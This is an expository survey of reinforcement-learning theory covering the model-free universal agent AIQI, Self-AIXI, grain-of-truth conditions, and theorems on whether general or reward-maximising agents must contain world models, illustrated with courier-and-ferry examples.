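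### AIQI, a universal agent that predicts its own return

Tables and parameters of this kind suit environments whose states recur. In the general setting for which Hutter designed AIXI, the relevant state may be the whole history, which never repeats. Every agent proven optimal in that setting was model-based until *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). Like AIXI, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture over a broad class of hypotheses, but its hypotheses are about returns instead of environments.

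Kim and Lee scale rewards and returns to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI counts rewards only up to a horizon of H steps, because later ones add little to the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a horizon of 44 steps lowers the return by less than 0.01. AIQI also rounds each return down to a multiple of 1/M, so it has only M possible returns to predict. With M = 10, a return of 0.57 becomes 0.5.

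The agent needs past returns in its history to learn from them, but it can't compute a return until the last reward in it arrives. Suppose H = 3 and the agent is about to act at step 10. It can compute the return from step 7, which covers the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, but not the return from step 8, which includes the reward at step 10. AIQI therefore writes a return into its history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the history at step 10 contains the returns from steps 1, 4 and 7, and the agent predicts the next in the series, the return from step 10. At step 11 it uses the returns from steps 2, 5 and 8 instead. AIQI keeps N predictors, one for each series, and uses them in turn.

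Each predictor is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. A hypothesis, which Kim and Lee call a return-predictor, assigns a probability to every possible return, given the history and the action under consideration. Bayes' rule updates the weights after a return is observed. For example, if a mixture contains only two hypotheses with equal weights, and one gave the observed return a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

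AIQI works out the average return that the mixture predicts for each action and takes the action with the highest average. With a small probability τ, it picks a random action instead. Its hypotheses may depend on past observations, so it can take a weather report into account, but it never forecasts the weather, simulates the environment or searches through future actions.

The return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so AIQI at first estimates the value of an action followed by its own mediocre behaviour. The proof shows that if the mixture contains the truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent experiences. Random exploration extends this to actions the agent would not otherwise take. Every action has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so every short departure from the agent's usual behaviour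 keeps some minimum probability, and the predictions for it must become accurate too. AIQI then nearly always takes the action that is best given its own later behaviour.

The remaining step is to get from one good action to a good policy. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's total shortfall, compared with the best possible policy, is at most its shortfall on the current action plus γ times its expected total shortfall one step later. Applying this bound repeatedly leaves a sum of small one-step shortfalls and a remainder so far in the future that discounting makes it negligible. The proof requires N to exceed H by a margin because the agent needs accurate predictions for each step of this chain.

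The resulting theorem says that for any tolerance ε > 0, there are settings for which AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that a shortfall of up to ε may remain in the long run. The settings that suffice are:

- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ))
- H large enough that γ^H ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10
- N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI can explore on one step in a thousand, distinguish 1,000 levels of return, look 66 steps ahead and keep 104 predictors. Kim and Lee also prove that its expected return in the mixture environment ξ, the quantity AIXI maximises, eventually comes within ε of AIXI's.

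AIQI explores, unlike the deterministic policies in Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which could miss a reward hidden behind a long run of "down". Inq's shortfall vanishes, but AIQI's may not, because AIQI explores at a constant rate. The theorem also sets no time limit on learning, and its proof gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes, because it relies on departures whose guaranteed probability can be tiny. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of a particular ten-step departure is 0.0005¹⁰, or about 10⁻³³.

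### The grain of truth

The theorem's main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that for every environment in the class, AIQI's mixtures contain the true probabilities of the returns AIQI receives when it acts there. The term comes from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict one another if each initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use.

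The condition is hard to meet because it is circular. AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, those depend on its predictions, and the predictions depend on which hypotheses the mixtures contain. Including every computable hypothesis does not guarantee that the condition is met, because an agent that mixes all of them is not computable, so its returns may not follow any computable rule.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a reflective oracle to solve the corresponding problem for players in games. The oracle answers whether a program will produce a given output with probability greater than p, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer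 implies. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would therefore be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, so it can answer "yes" half the time, and the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

Kim and Lee define AIQI's hypotheses as all the return-predictors that a program with a reflective oracle can estimate to any desired precision. If such a program can also estimate the environment's probabilities, then AIQI's own returns fall within this class and the condition holds. The oracle is not an ordinary program, but Wyeth and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely, though it cannot generally calculate how close it has come.

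AIXI avoids this difficulty when it acts alone. It computes its future actions by maximising expected reward, so its mixture only has to contain the environment. AIQI has no environment model, but its hypotheses about return have to account for the effects of its own future actions.

### Learning from someone else's records

AIQI also lacks a guarantee that AIXI has about learning from a record of another policy's actions. An agent is self-optimising for such records if the value it would achieve by taking over approaches the best possible as the record grows. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a given class of environments and a given policy generating the record, then AIXI is too. Kim and Lee prove that this is not true of AIQI.

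The counterexample uses short episodes that give a reward only at the end. In a three-step version, choosing action 1 three times gives a reward of 1. Starting with action 1 and then doing anything else gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. The policy that produced the records often started with action 1 but completed the run in only 15% of those episodes. In the records, starting with action 1 therefore gives an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI learns to prefer the certain 0.3. When AIQI takes over, it will nearly always start with the wrong action. AIXI would learn from the same records that choosing action 1 three times gives 1, and would do that.

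AIQI gets the wrong answer from these records because it averages complete returns, which include the record-keeper's mistakes, not because it lacks a model. Q-learning has no model either, but it could learn the right answer from the same records if its states included the actions taken so far in the episode. Its update values the next state by the best action there, whatever the record-keeper did next.

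### AIQI in three small games

Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, against MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that had learned Pac-Man. Both use context tree weighting, a fast method that mixes predictions based on shorter and longer stretches of recent history. MC-AIXI-CTW uses this method to predict observations and rewards, then simulates up to 200 possible futures before each action. AIQI-CTW uses it to predict returns, without simulating any futures.

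The tests were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it, a three-card form of poker, and a four-by-four grid with a goal square. Over eight runs of each, AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time in all three games. Much of this advantage arose because simulation slows MC-AIXI-CTW down, so AIQI-CTW could take many more steps in the same time. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for its rival. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally if it has orders of magnitude more computation. The results therefore favour AIQI-CTW when computation is scarce, but they don't show that it learns more from each trial. The program also set N equal to H, without the margin that the proof needs.

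### Self-AIXI: a model of the world and of oneself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is intermediate between AIXI and AIQI. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture of policies, ζ, which it uses to predict its own actions. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, each policy's weight in ζ depends on how accurately that policy has predicted the agent's actions.

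Self-AIXI maximises only over its current action, whereas AIXI maximises over every action up to the horizon. For later steps, Self-AIXI assumes it will act as ζ predicts and averages over those predicted actions.

| Agent | What it learns to predict | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards | Searches over all future courses of action |
| Self-AIXI | Observations, rewards and its own actions | Compares current actions, assuming it will later act as predicted |
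| AIQI | Its own return | Takes the action with the highest predicted return, with some random exploration |

Self-AIXI is still model-based, since it uses an environment model to choose. What it gives up is the search.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, but their proof had gaps. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it assumed the policy class contained Self-AIXI's own policy, without constructing such a class. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, which they solve with a reflective oracle. The proof also needed the agent to be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on its estimates for actions it doesn't take. Nobody had shown that even one combination of policies and environments meets this condition, though Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable ones do, apart from a few exotic exceptions.

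Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved the conjecture with an environment that has two actions, "up" and "down". "Up" gives a reward R until the agent first chooses "down", and 0 from then on. "Down" gives 1 if the previous action was also "down", and otherwise 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and R of 0.85, always going "up" is worth 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always going "down" gives no reward on the first step and 1 on every later step, which is worth 0.9.

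Now suppose that Self-AIXI has an almost perfect model of this environment, but its model of itself predicts that it will always go "up". It expects that after one "down" it would return to "up" and earn nothing, so it assigns almost no value to "down". It therefore goes "up" at every step, as its self-model predicted. AIXI, with the same beliefs about the environment, would plan a run of "down" and carry it out.

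With Leike and Hutter's bad prior, a false belief about the environment kept the agent in its routine. Here the agent is right about the environment and wrong only about what it would do after leaving its routine, which it never does. Meulemans and colleagues obtain these beliefs from a Solomonoff prior by choosing a universal computer that favours them, and they prove that planning any fixed number of steps ahead doesn't remove the problem. The example shows that a grain of truth doesn't guarantee success, but not that Self-AIXI usually fails, because the choice of computer is contrived.

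Kim and Lee fix this by having Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ, as AIQI does. In the example, one accidental "down" breaks the habit, because a second "down" then gives a reward of 1 immediately and looks better even if the agent doesn't expect to act well later. In general, exploration makes the agent learn how it behaves after unusual actions. Kim and Lee prove that, with this change, Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal without the off-policy condition, though it still needs a grain of truth. How far it remains from optimal depends on τ.

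### Do policy gradients avoid prediction altogether?

Given unlimited computation and a grain of truth, AIQI can come close to optimal behaviour in a very broad class of environments without predicting its observations. But, like Q-learning, it must predict the returns of actions to choose between them.

The simplest policy-gradient agent also does without value estimates, so in a narrow sense it can improve its reward without predicting anything. The Q-learner's 5.0 for the ferry was an estimate of future earnings, and it became wrong when the market raised its price. The policy-gradient courier's θ only sets how often it takes the ferry. A value of 0.5 means 62% of days, which may be unwise, but θ can't be inaccurate because it doesn't estimate anything.

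In practice, most policy-gradient methods still use prediction to reduce noise. They subtract a baseline, usually a learned estimate of the state's value, from the return before each update. If the courier chooses evenly between the two routes, the average payment is 5.7. With that as the baseline, a successful road trip counts as 0.3 instead of 6, so it no longer causes a large increase in the probability of choosing the road that later updates have to reverse. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. A bad value estimate used this way therefore only slows learning, whereas a bad Q-value can lead directly to a bad choice.

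Such methods have no guarantee like AIQI's. Following the gradient can leave a policy where every small change makes it worse but a large one would make it better. Optimal Direct Policy Search, which Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, avoids this by going through all computable policies and scoring each in repeated trials. According to Kim and Lee, it assumes that tasks come in episodes of limited length, so that each policy gets a fresh start. They leave a universal agent based on policy search to future work. Even Optimal Direct Policy Search has to use a policy's past score to estimate its future reward.

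Meulemans and colleagues make a broader objection to model-free learning. They call it retrospective because it improves the policy using past data, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption fails when the environment contains other agents who are also learning. If the ferry's owner raises the fare whenever couriers start to sail more often, a courier who repeats what worked last month will always be acting on an outdated fare. They conclude that such settings require prediction models.

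The objection applies to REINFORCE and ordinary Q-learning, but not to every agent without an environment model. AIQI's hypotheses can depend on the whole history, so one of them could be that returns from the ferry fall after a busy month. Kim and Lee prove that several AIQI agents, if each has a grain of truth about the others, eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. AIQI needs a prediction of return to anticipate change, and the simplest policy-gradient agent lacks one.

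The two approaches overlap in agents built on large language models. Meulemans and colleagues describe the usual method as training a network to predict text, then improving it with model-free reinforcement learning, which uses the predictor only as the starting policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't use the network's predictions to plan, but the policy it adjusts has already learned a great deal from predicting text.

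## Must an agent that can pursue many goals contain a model of its environment?

A courier paid for only one kind of delivery can ignore anything that doesn't affect the payment, but if the orders change every day, a fact that is useless today may matter tomorrow. Researchers have tried to turn this intuition into a proof that an agent with many goals must contain a model of its environment, and several theorems have resulted. The best known, from 1970, proves much less than its title suggests. Results from 2025 and 2026 are stronger, but they depend on exactly which goals the agent can achieve.

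### The good regulator theorem

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, supplied the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to the state S of a system with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. In a heated room, for example, S is the weather, R is the heater's setting and Z is the room's temperature. Regulation is successful, by their definition, if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

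H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over all outcomes z

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose that in mild weather the regulator sometimes sets the temperature to 20°C and sometimes to 18°C. If 20°C is the more common temperature overall, always choosing it in mild weather would make the distribution more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not yet successful. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, where a coin toss in one state leaves an entropy of 0.65 bits and a fixed choice reduces it to zero. A successful regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome.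 The simplest regulator doesn't do even that, because Conant and Ashby count it as needless complexity.

They call h a model of the system, and conclude that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. But h can be a constant. If one setting keeps a room at 20°C in any weather, a regulator that always uses it satisfies the theorem, although its action carries no information about the weather. Low entropy also need not be useful, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) counts as successful.

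The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, and Li and colleagues consider the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But this interpretation is optional, and another with a simpler model may make more sense.

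John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds conditions under which a regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model. For example, a courier reads a long weather bulletin in the morning, keeps only a short note of it, and learns in the afternoon which job to do. One bulletin implies a 60% chance of a calm sea and another implies 70%. The job offers either 10 for a crossing that succeeds only in calm weather or a certain 6.5 for staying on land. The best choice is to stay after the first bulletin and cross after the second, so the notes must differ. Two bulletins that imply the same chance never require different choices, so the shortest possible note is the same for both. If the jobs are varied enough to separate every pair of forecasts in this way, the shortest note that allows optimal choices contains only the probabilities the bulletin implies.

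The argument works only if the agent chooses optimally, information arrives in stages, the range of later tasks is rich enough, and storage is so scarce that the agent keeps as little as possible. Without the storage condition, the courier could keep the bulletin. The note describes a state, here the weather, and it is a world model only if that state includes how the environment responds to actions. Wentworth did identify what the original theorem lacked, which is uncertainty about the task. A regulator with one task may get by with a constant, but it has to keep whatever might matter when it doesn't yet know its task.

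### The internal model principle

*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proves a more substantial result for a narrower class of systems, linear ones, in which the combined effect of two causes is the sum of their separate effects. To keep a quantity on target despite outside disturbances, even if the system's parameters change slightly, a controller must use feedback from that quantity, and the feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances.

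A car's cruise control illustrates the principle. Suppose it opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the target speed. A long hill requires extra throttle all the way up, but this controller supplies it only while the car is too slow, so the car settles below the target. Adding a fixed amount of throttle would work until the engine wears or the load changes. A better controller adds up the errors over time and sets the throttle by the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and the throttle then stays at the level the hill requires. A component that adds up errors can produce a constant signal even when the error is zero, and a steady hill is a constant disturbance, so in this sense the controller contains a model of the hill. Hills that rise and fall in a regular wave would require a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

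Wonham (2018) asserts the principle for a very general class of systems, including nonlinear ones. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* treats it more cautiously, as a template for many possible theorems that each need their own technical assumptions.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* points out that such a controller models how its surroundings change, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator only responds to their current state. But the controller's actions don't affect the disturbance. The hill is the same whether the car speeds up or slows down, so a model of the hill alone doesn't predict the effects of actions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) proves that, for systems without outside inputs, an observer can interpret a controller with such a model as a Bayesian reasoner. Imran Thobani objects that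 both principles define a model so loosely that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. Thobani argues that a model must make predictions the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

### Goals made of sub-goals

Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, its policy contains an approximate transition function, however the agent learned that policy. Their theorem answers an argument against models from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to it directly.

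They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so no mistake is irreversible.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the number of goals in the list. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Finding the engineer is better if the repair is difficult, so the robot's choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed.

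The agent need not be perfect. For every composite goal of depth at most n, its chance of success must reach a certain fraction of the best chance any policy could have:

P(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy)

The failure rate δ is a form of regret. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

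Theorem 1 states that, for any such agent with n greater than 1, an outsider can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy would give an equally accurate estimate if it could handle goals of depth 901. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

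Under the formula, an agent can also meet the standard without having learned much about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability.

Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues show how to recover the model from the policy and the goals. Their theorem assumes only that the agent achieves a level of success that an experimenter can measure, whereas Savage assumes that the agent is rational.

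### How bets reveal a probability

The proof turns each transition probability into a series of bets. Suppose a new ferry completes each crossing with probability 0.7, and an outsider wants to discover this number by giving a courier goals. Each goal sets a number k, and the courier can meet it in two ways. Either it first raises a white flag and at most k of its next ten crossings succeed, or it first raises a red flag and more than k succeed. The courier has to attempt all ten crossings whichever flag it raises, returning to the dock after each one. It can't influence how many succeed, so its only real decision is which flag to raise.

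| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal courier bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. The bet switches at the median number of successes, and a median of 7 out of 10 is possible only if the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the switch would come at 70, which narrows the range to 0.694–0.704. The outsider needs to see only the courier's first action for each goal, not any of the crossings.

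An imperfect courier may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With a failure rate of 0.1, the courier must reach nine tenths of the best bet's success probability of 0.65, which is 0.585. Betting on "at most 6" would succeed with probability 0.35, so the switch still has to come at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for boarding the ferry and one for the result, and the flag adds one more to the total, so ten attempts need a depth of 21 and fifty need a depth of 101. Repeating the procedure for every transition yields the whole model. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to depth n, but their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition.

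The same procedure can recover an agent's beliefs even when they are false. If the agent pursues its goals almost optimally according to its own model, the switches reveal the probabilities in that model. This needs weaker assumptions than Savage's theorem, because the agent doesn't have to rank all its options or act perfectly on its beliefs.

### Agents with only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no other formula can give one if the agent is myopic, meaning it pursues only goals that its next step will settle.

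To choose optimally, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to bring about a given set of states on the next step. If an optimal courier always takes the road when it has to deliver on the next step, the road must be at least as reliable as the ferry. But the courier could make the same choice whether the chances of success were 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the choices of an optimal myopic agent are compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for any single transition probability. Longer goals reveal more about these probabilities because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes, and the better choice then depends on the size of the probability.

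### A test with 20 states

The same paper tests the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action can lead to at most five different states. The researchers trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then queried the agents with a simpler series of bets, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures.

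Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the recovered models. The models were still fairly accurate. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The researchers also estimated the greatest goal depth each agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, which matches the form of the theorem's bound.

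Asking the same agents deeper questions reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. For the best-trained agents, raising the depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but raising it further to 600 cut it only to 0.031. This is probably because these agents planned with an explicit model learned from limited data. In 10,000 steps, an agent tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about 100 times on average, so its own estimates were rough.

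The extraction program had access only to the agents' choices, not their models. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when an agent violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers built a model into every agent they tested, so the experiment isn't evidence that agents trained without a model develop one.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that can't see the whole state. An agent that chooses every bet by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment, so the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent below that rate has to favour the better bet whenever the two bets' chances of success differ enough. Randomness makes the estimate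 less precise. For fifty attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the error bound is about 0.12 for an agent that randomises, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as three successful crossings in a row or a single failure. If the ferry gets through with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal courier bets on the successes. If the choice is instead between four successes in a row and a single failure, it bets on the failure, because four successes have a probability of only 0.240. These two choices show that the ferry's probability of getting through is between 0.68 and 0.72. With these goals the error falls as (log n)/n, which is eventually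 much faster than 1/√n.

The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even for an agent that sees nothing. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually board the ferry ten times without knowing where it is. Once it has placed its bet, moving at random is optimal, so only the bet requires knowledge of the environment. Because the goals refer to the true states, the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. The result might also be false if the agent were rewarded for speed.

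In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks instead what an agent must be able to predict about its own observations. Each task is a bet on whether certain observations will follow a given sequence of actions. The agent's failure rate has to be low only on average over the tasks, and its policy may be stochastic. If an outcome has a probability of 0.75, a wrong bet succeeds a third as often as the right one, so it loses two thirds of the achievable success. An agent with an average failure rate of 0.05 on such bets can therefore bet wrongly at most 7.5% of the time.

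This constrains the agent's memory. Suppose a courier reaches a foggy dock on two days. The morning forecast implied a 75% chance of getting across on one day and 25% on the other, but the dock looks the same. If the courier's memory is also the same, it will bet the same way on both days about whether it can cross. It will then be right half the time on average, which is one third below the best possible rate of three quarters. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes the two days. Such a memory resembles a belief about hidden states, but it only has to separate histories that call for confident and opposite bets.

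Even if an agent wins such bets as often as possible, its choices show only which outcome is more likely, not by how much. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, as Savage did with the wheel. Varying that chance to find where the agent's preference switches gives the probability of each outcome the tasks cover. Recovering a compact set of rules for how the predictions change over time requires further assumptions.

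Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals implicitly encodes a model of how observations follow from actions. Their proof uses an environment that restarts after each episode, so an outsider can recreate the same history many times and query the agent at that point. Recreating a history exactly can take a huge number of attempts. Accepting histories that leave the agent in nearly the same state of belief reduces this number exponentially and adds only a small, bounded error. The method doesn't cover environments that never restart or agents that aren't optimal.

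### New goals and new environments

A general agent might also have to cope with changes in the environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts well to a large enough set of such changes. Richens and colleagues later showed that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment.

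Suppose the state includes whether the sea is rough and whether the harbour is flying a warning flag, and both can change in the same step. To plan for any goal, a courier needs to know how often each combination follows each action. The courier can't tell from those frequencies whether rough seas cause the flag or the flag causes rough seas, and doesn't need to know this to pursue a new goal in the same harbour. But the direction matters if the harbour master decides to fly the flag every day, because a courier who thinks the flag causes rough seas will then wrongly expect rough seas every day.

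Neither kind of competence guarantees an answer to counterfactual questions, which Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition function doesn't in general settle.

### Are the goals only questions about frequencies?

The goals in these proofs are unlike those people normally set, such as getting a courier through as often as possible rather than at most six times out of ten. They amount to questions about how often a transition occurs, so an agent that answers them well unsurprisingly has information about frequencies. Cifuentes makes a similar point about the proof for hidden states, where the goals depend on the environment only through the one probability they test, so an agent that has that probability needs only arithmetic.

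Richens and colleagues describe the goals as simple either-or navigation tasks. They note that a small set of them is enough and expect that many other sets of tasks would work too. Their second extraction method and Cifuentes's pairs of sequences partly support this, since both use simpler goals, but those goals also consist of repeated attempts at a single transition. An agent that succeeds at every goal up to some depth must succeed at these, so the conclusion holds for that agent. The theorem does not cover an agent that is good at many useful tasks but has never had to compare how often such attempts succeed.

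Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. A courier whose orders never mention the colour of a boat need not learn how colours change, unless colour helps to predict something the orders do mention. An agent with a low average failure rate can also be badly wrong about a few transitions.

The proof also depends on the agent always being able to return to an earlier state, since the bets require repeated attempts. This excludes environments with traps. A courier may know that a route can be fatal, but no goal that requires ten trips along it could reveal how likely the courier thinks death is on each trip. Richens and colleagues expect that general agents would need to learn even more in realistic environments, but their proof doesn't establish this.

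### Containing information and using it

When the theorem applies, the agent's policy determines an approximate transition function. Richens and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

An agent could look up its bets in a stored list and never predict anything, yet an outsider could recover an accurate model of the environment from that list. The paper's test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With fifty attempts for each, the proof uses about 100,000 bets, and an ordinary computer could store the right first action for every one.

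No list could cover all goals, since by Cifuentes's formula that environment has around 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, goals with just two alternatives of depth 1. An agent that handled all of these, and deeper goals too, would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. But this argument, like Wentworth's, relies on limited storage, and it goes beyond what Theorem 1 proves.

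The objection to the good regulator theorem does not apply to the recovered model. A constant policy could not pass the bets, and the model predicts what will follow each action, so anyone who knows the environment can check whether the model is right. The model meets only part of Thobani's standard, because an outsider can use its predictions but the agent may not be able to. If the agent is a neural network, the information must be present in its internal activity, since that activity determines its choices. Finding out whether the network uses this information requires experiments on the network.

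Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true of what an agent has to learn, but not of how it learns or chooses. An agent could acquire its policy by trial and error, never simulate a future, and still meet the conditions of the theorem. But it would still have to learn how its environment works, and avoiding that difficulty was one of the main attractions of model-free methods. Where it is impossible to learn an accurate model, they argue, no agent can be sure of succeeding at new long-term goals without further learning as it pursues them. They also hope that people could extract models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do, and use those models to check the agents' plans.

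AIQI comes close to optimal behaviour by predicting only its own return, but it isn't a counterexample to Theorem 1, because it pursues one fixed reward and doesn't accept goals. An outsider can't ask it to bet on "at most 6" and then on "at most 7". Suppose a designer included the current goal in AIQI's observations and gave it a reward of 1 for achieving that goal. Apart from discounting, the return it predicted for raising the white flag would then be the chance of at most k successes. If it bet well enough on every goal, Theorem 1 would apply, and an outsider could work out from its bets how often the ferry gets through, even though AIQI never predicts a crossing. Harwood and colleagues took up a separate problem in 2026, which is how much an outsider can learn from the behaviour of an agent that has only one reward.

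## How much of the environment must an agent know to maximise one reward?

An agent with a single reward never faces the varied bets that would reveal how likely an outcome is. Its policy gives one action for each state, so an outsider who sees those actions learns only which choices are best. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much such a policy reveals about the environment. Other researchers have asked which facts a model must get right for one reward, and how much more experience an agent needs to prepare for every reward.

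### The information in an optimal policy

Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent sees the state, and its reward depends only on the state. A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. An observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible transition functions as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The information gained is exactly

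I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits

The left-hand side is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning the policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the environment. The result holds for every reward that isn't the same in all states, whether the agent maximises its discounted return, its long-run average reward or its total reward over a fixed number of steps. If there is only one step, the agent must have some chance of starting in each state.

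The proof first shows that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. The difference in value between two policies varies smoothly with the transition probabilities and isn't zero everywhere. Two policies can therefore have equal value only in a set of environments with no volume, just as two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 are almost never equal.

The other step is a symmetry argument. Suppose a courier works from two towns, each with a road and a ferry. In any environment where the road is the best choice in both towns, exchanging the effects of the road and the ferry in the second town makes the ferry the best choice there and leaves the road best in the first. This exchange pairs every environment of the first kind with exactly one of the second kind, so the two kinds fill equal volumes. The same argument works for any two policies, so each of the four policies is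 optimal in a quarter of all environments, and learning which one is optimal gives the observer 2 bits. In general, learning the optimal policy narrows a volume V to V/mⁿ, which gives log V − log(V/mⁿ) = n log m.

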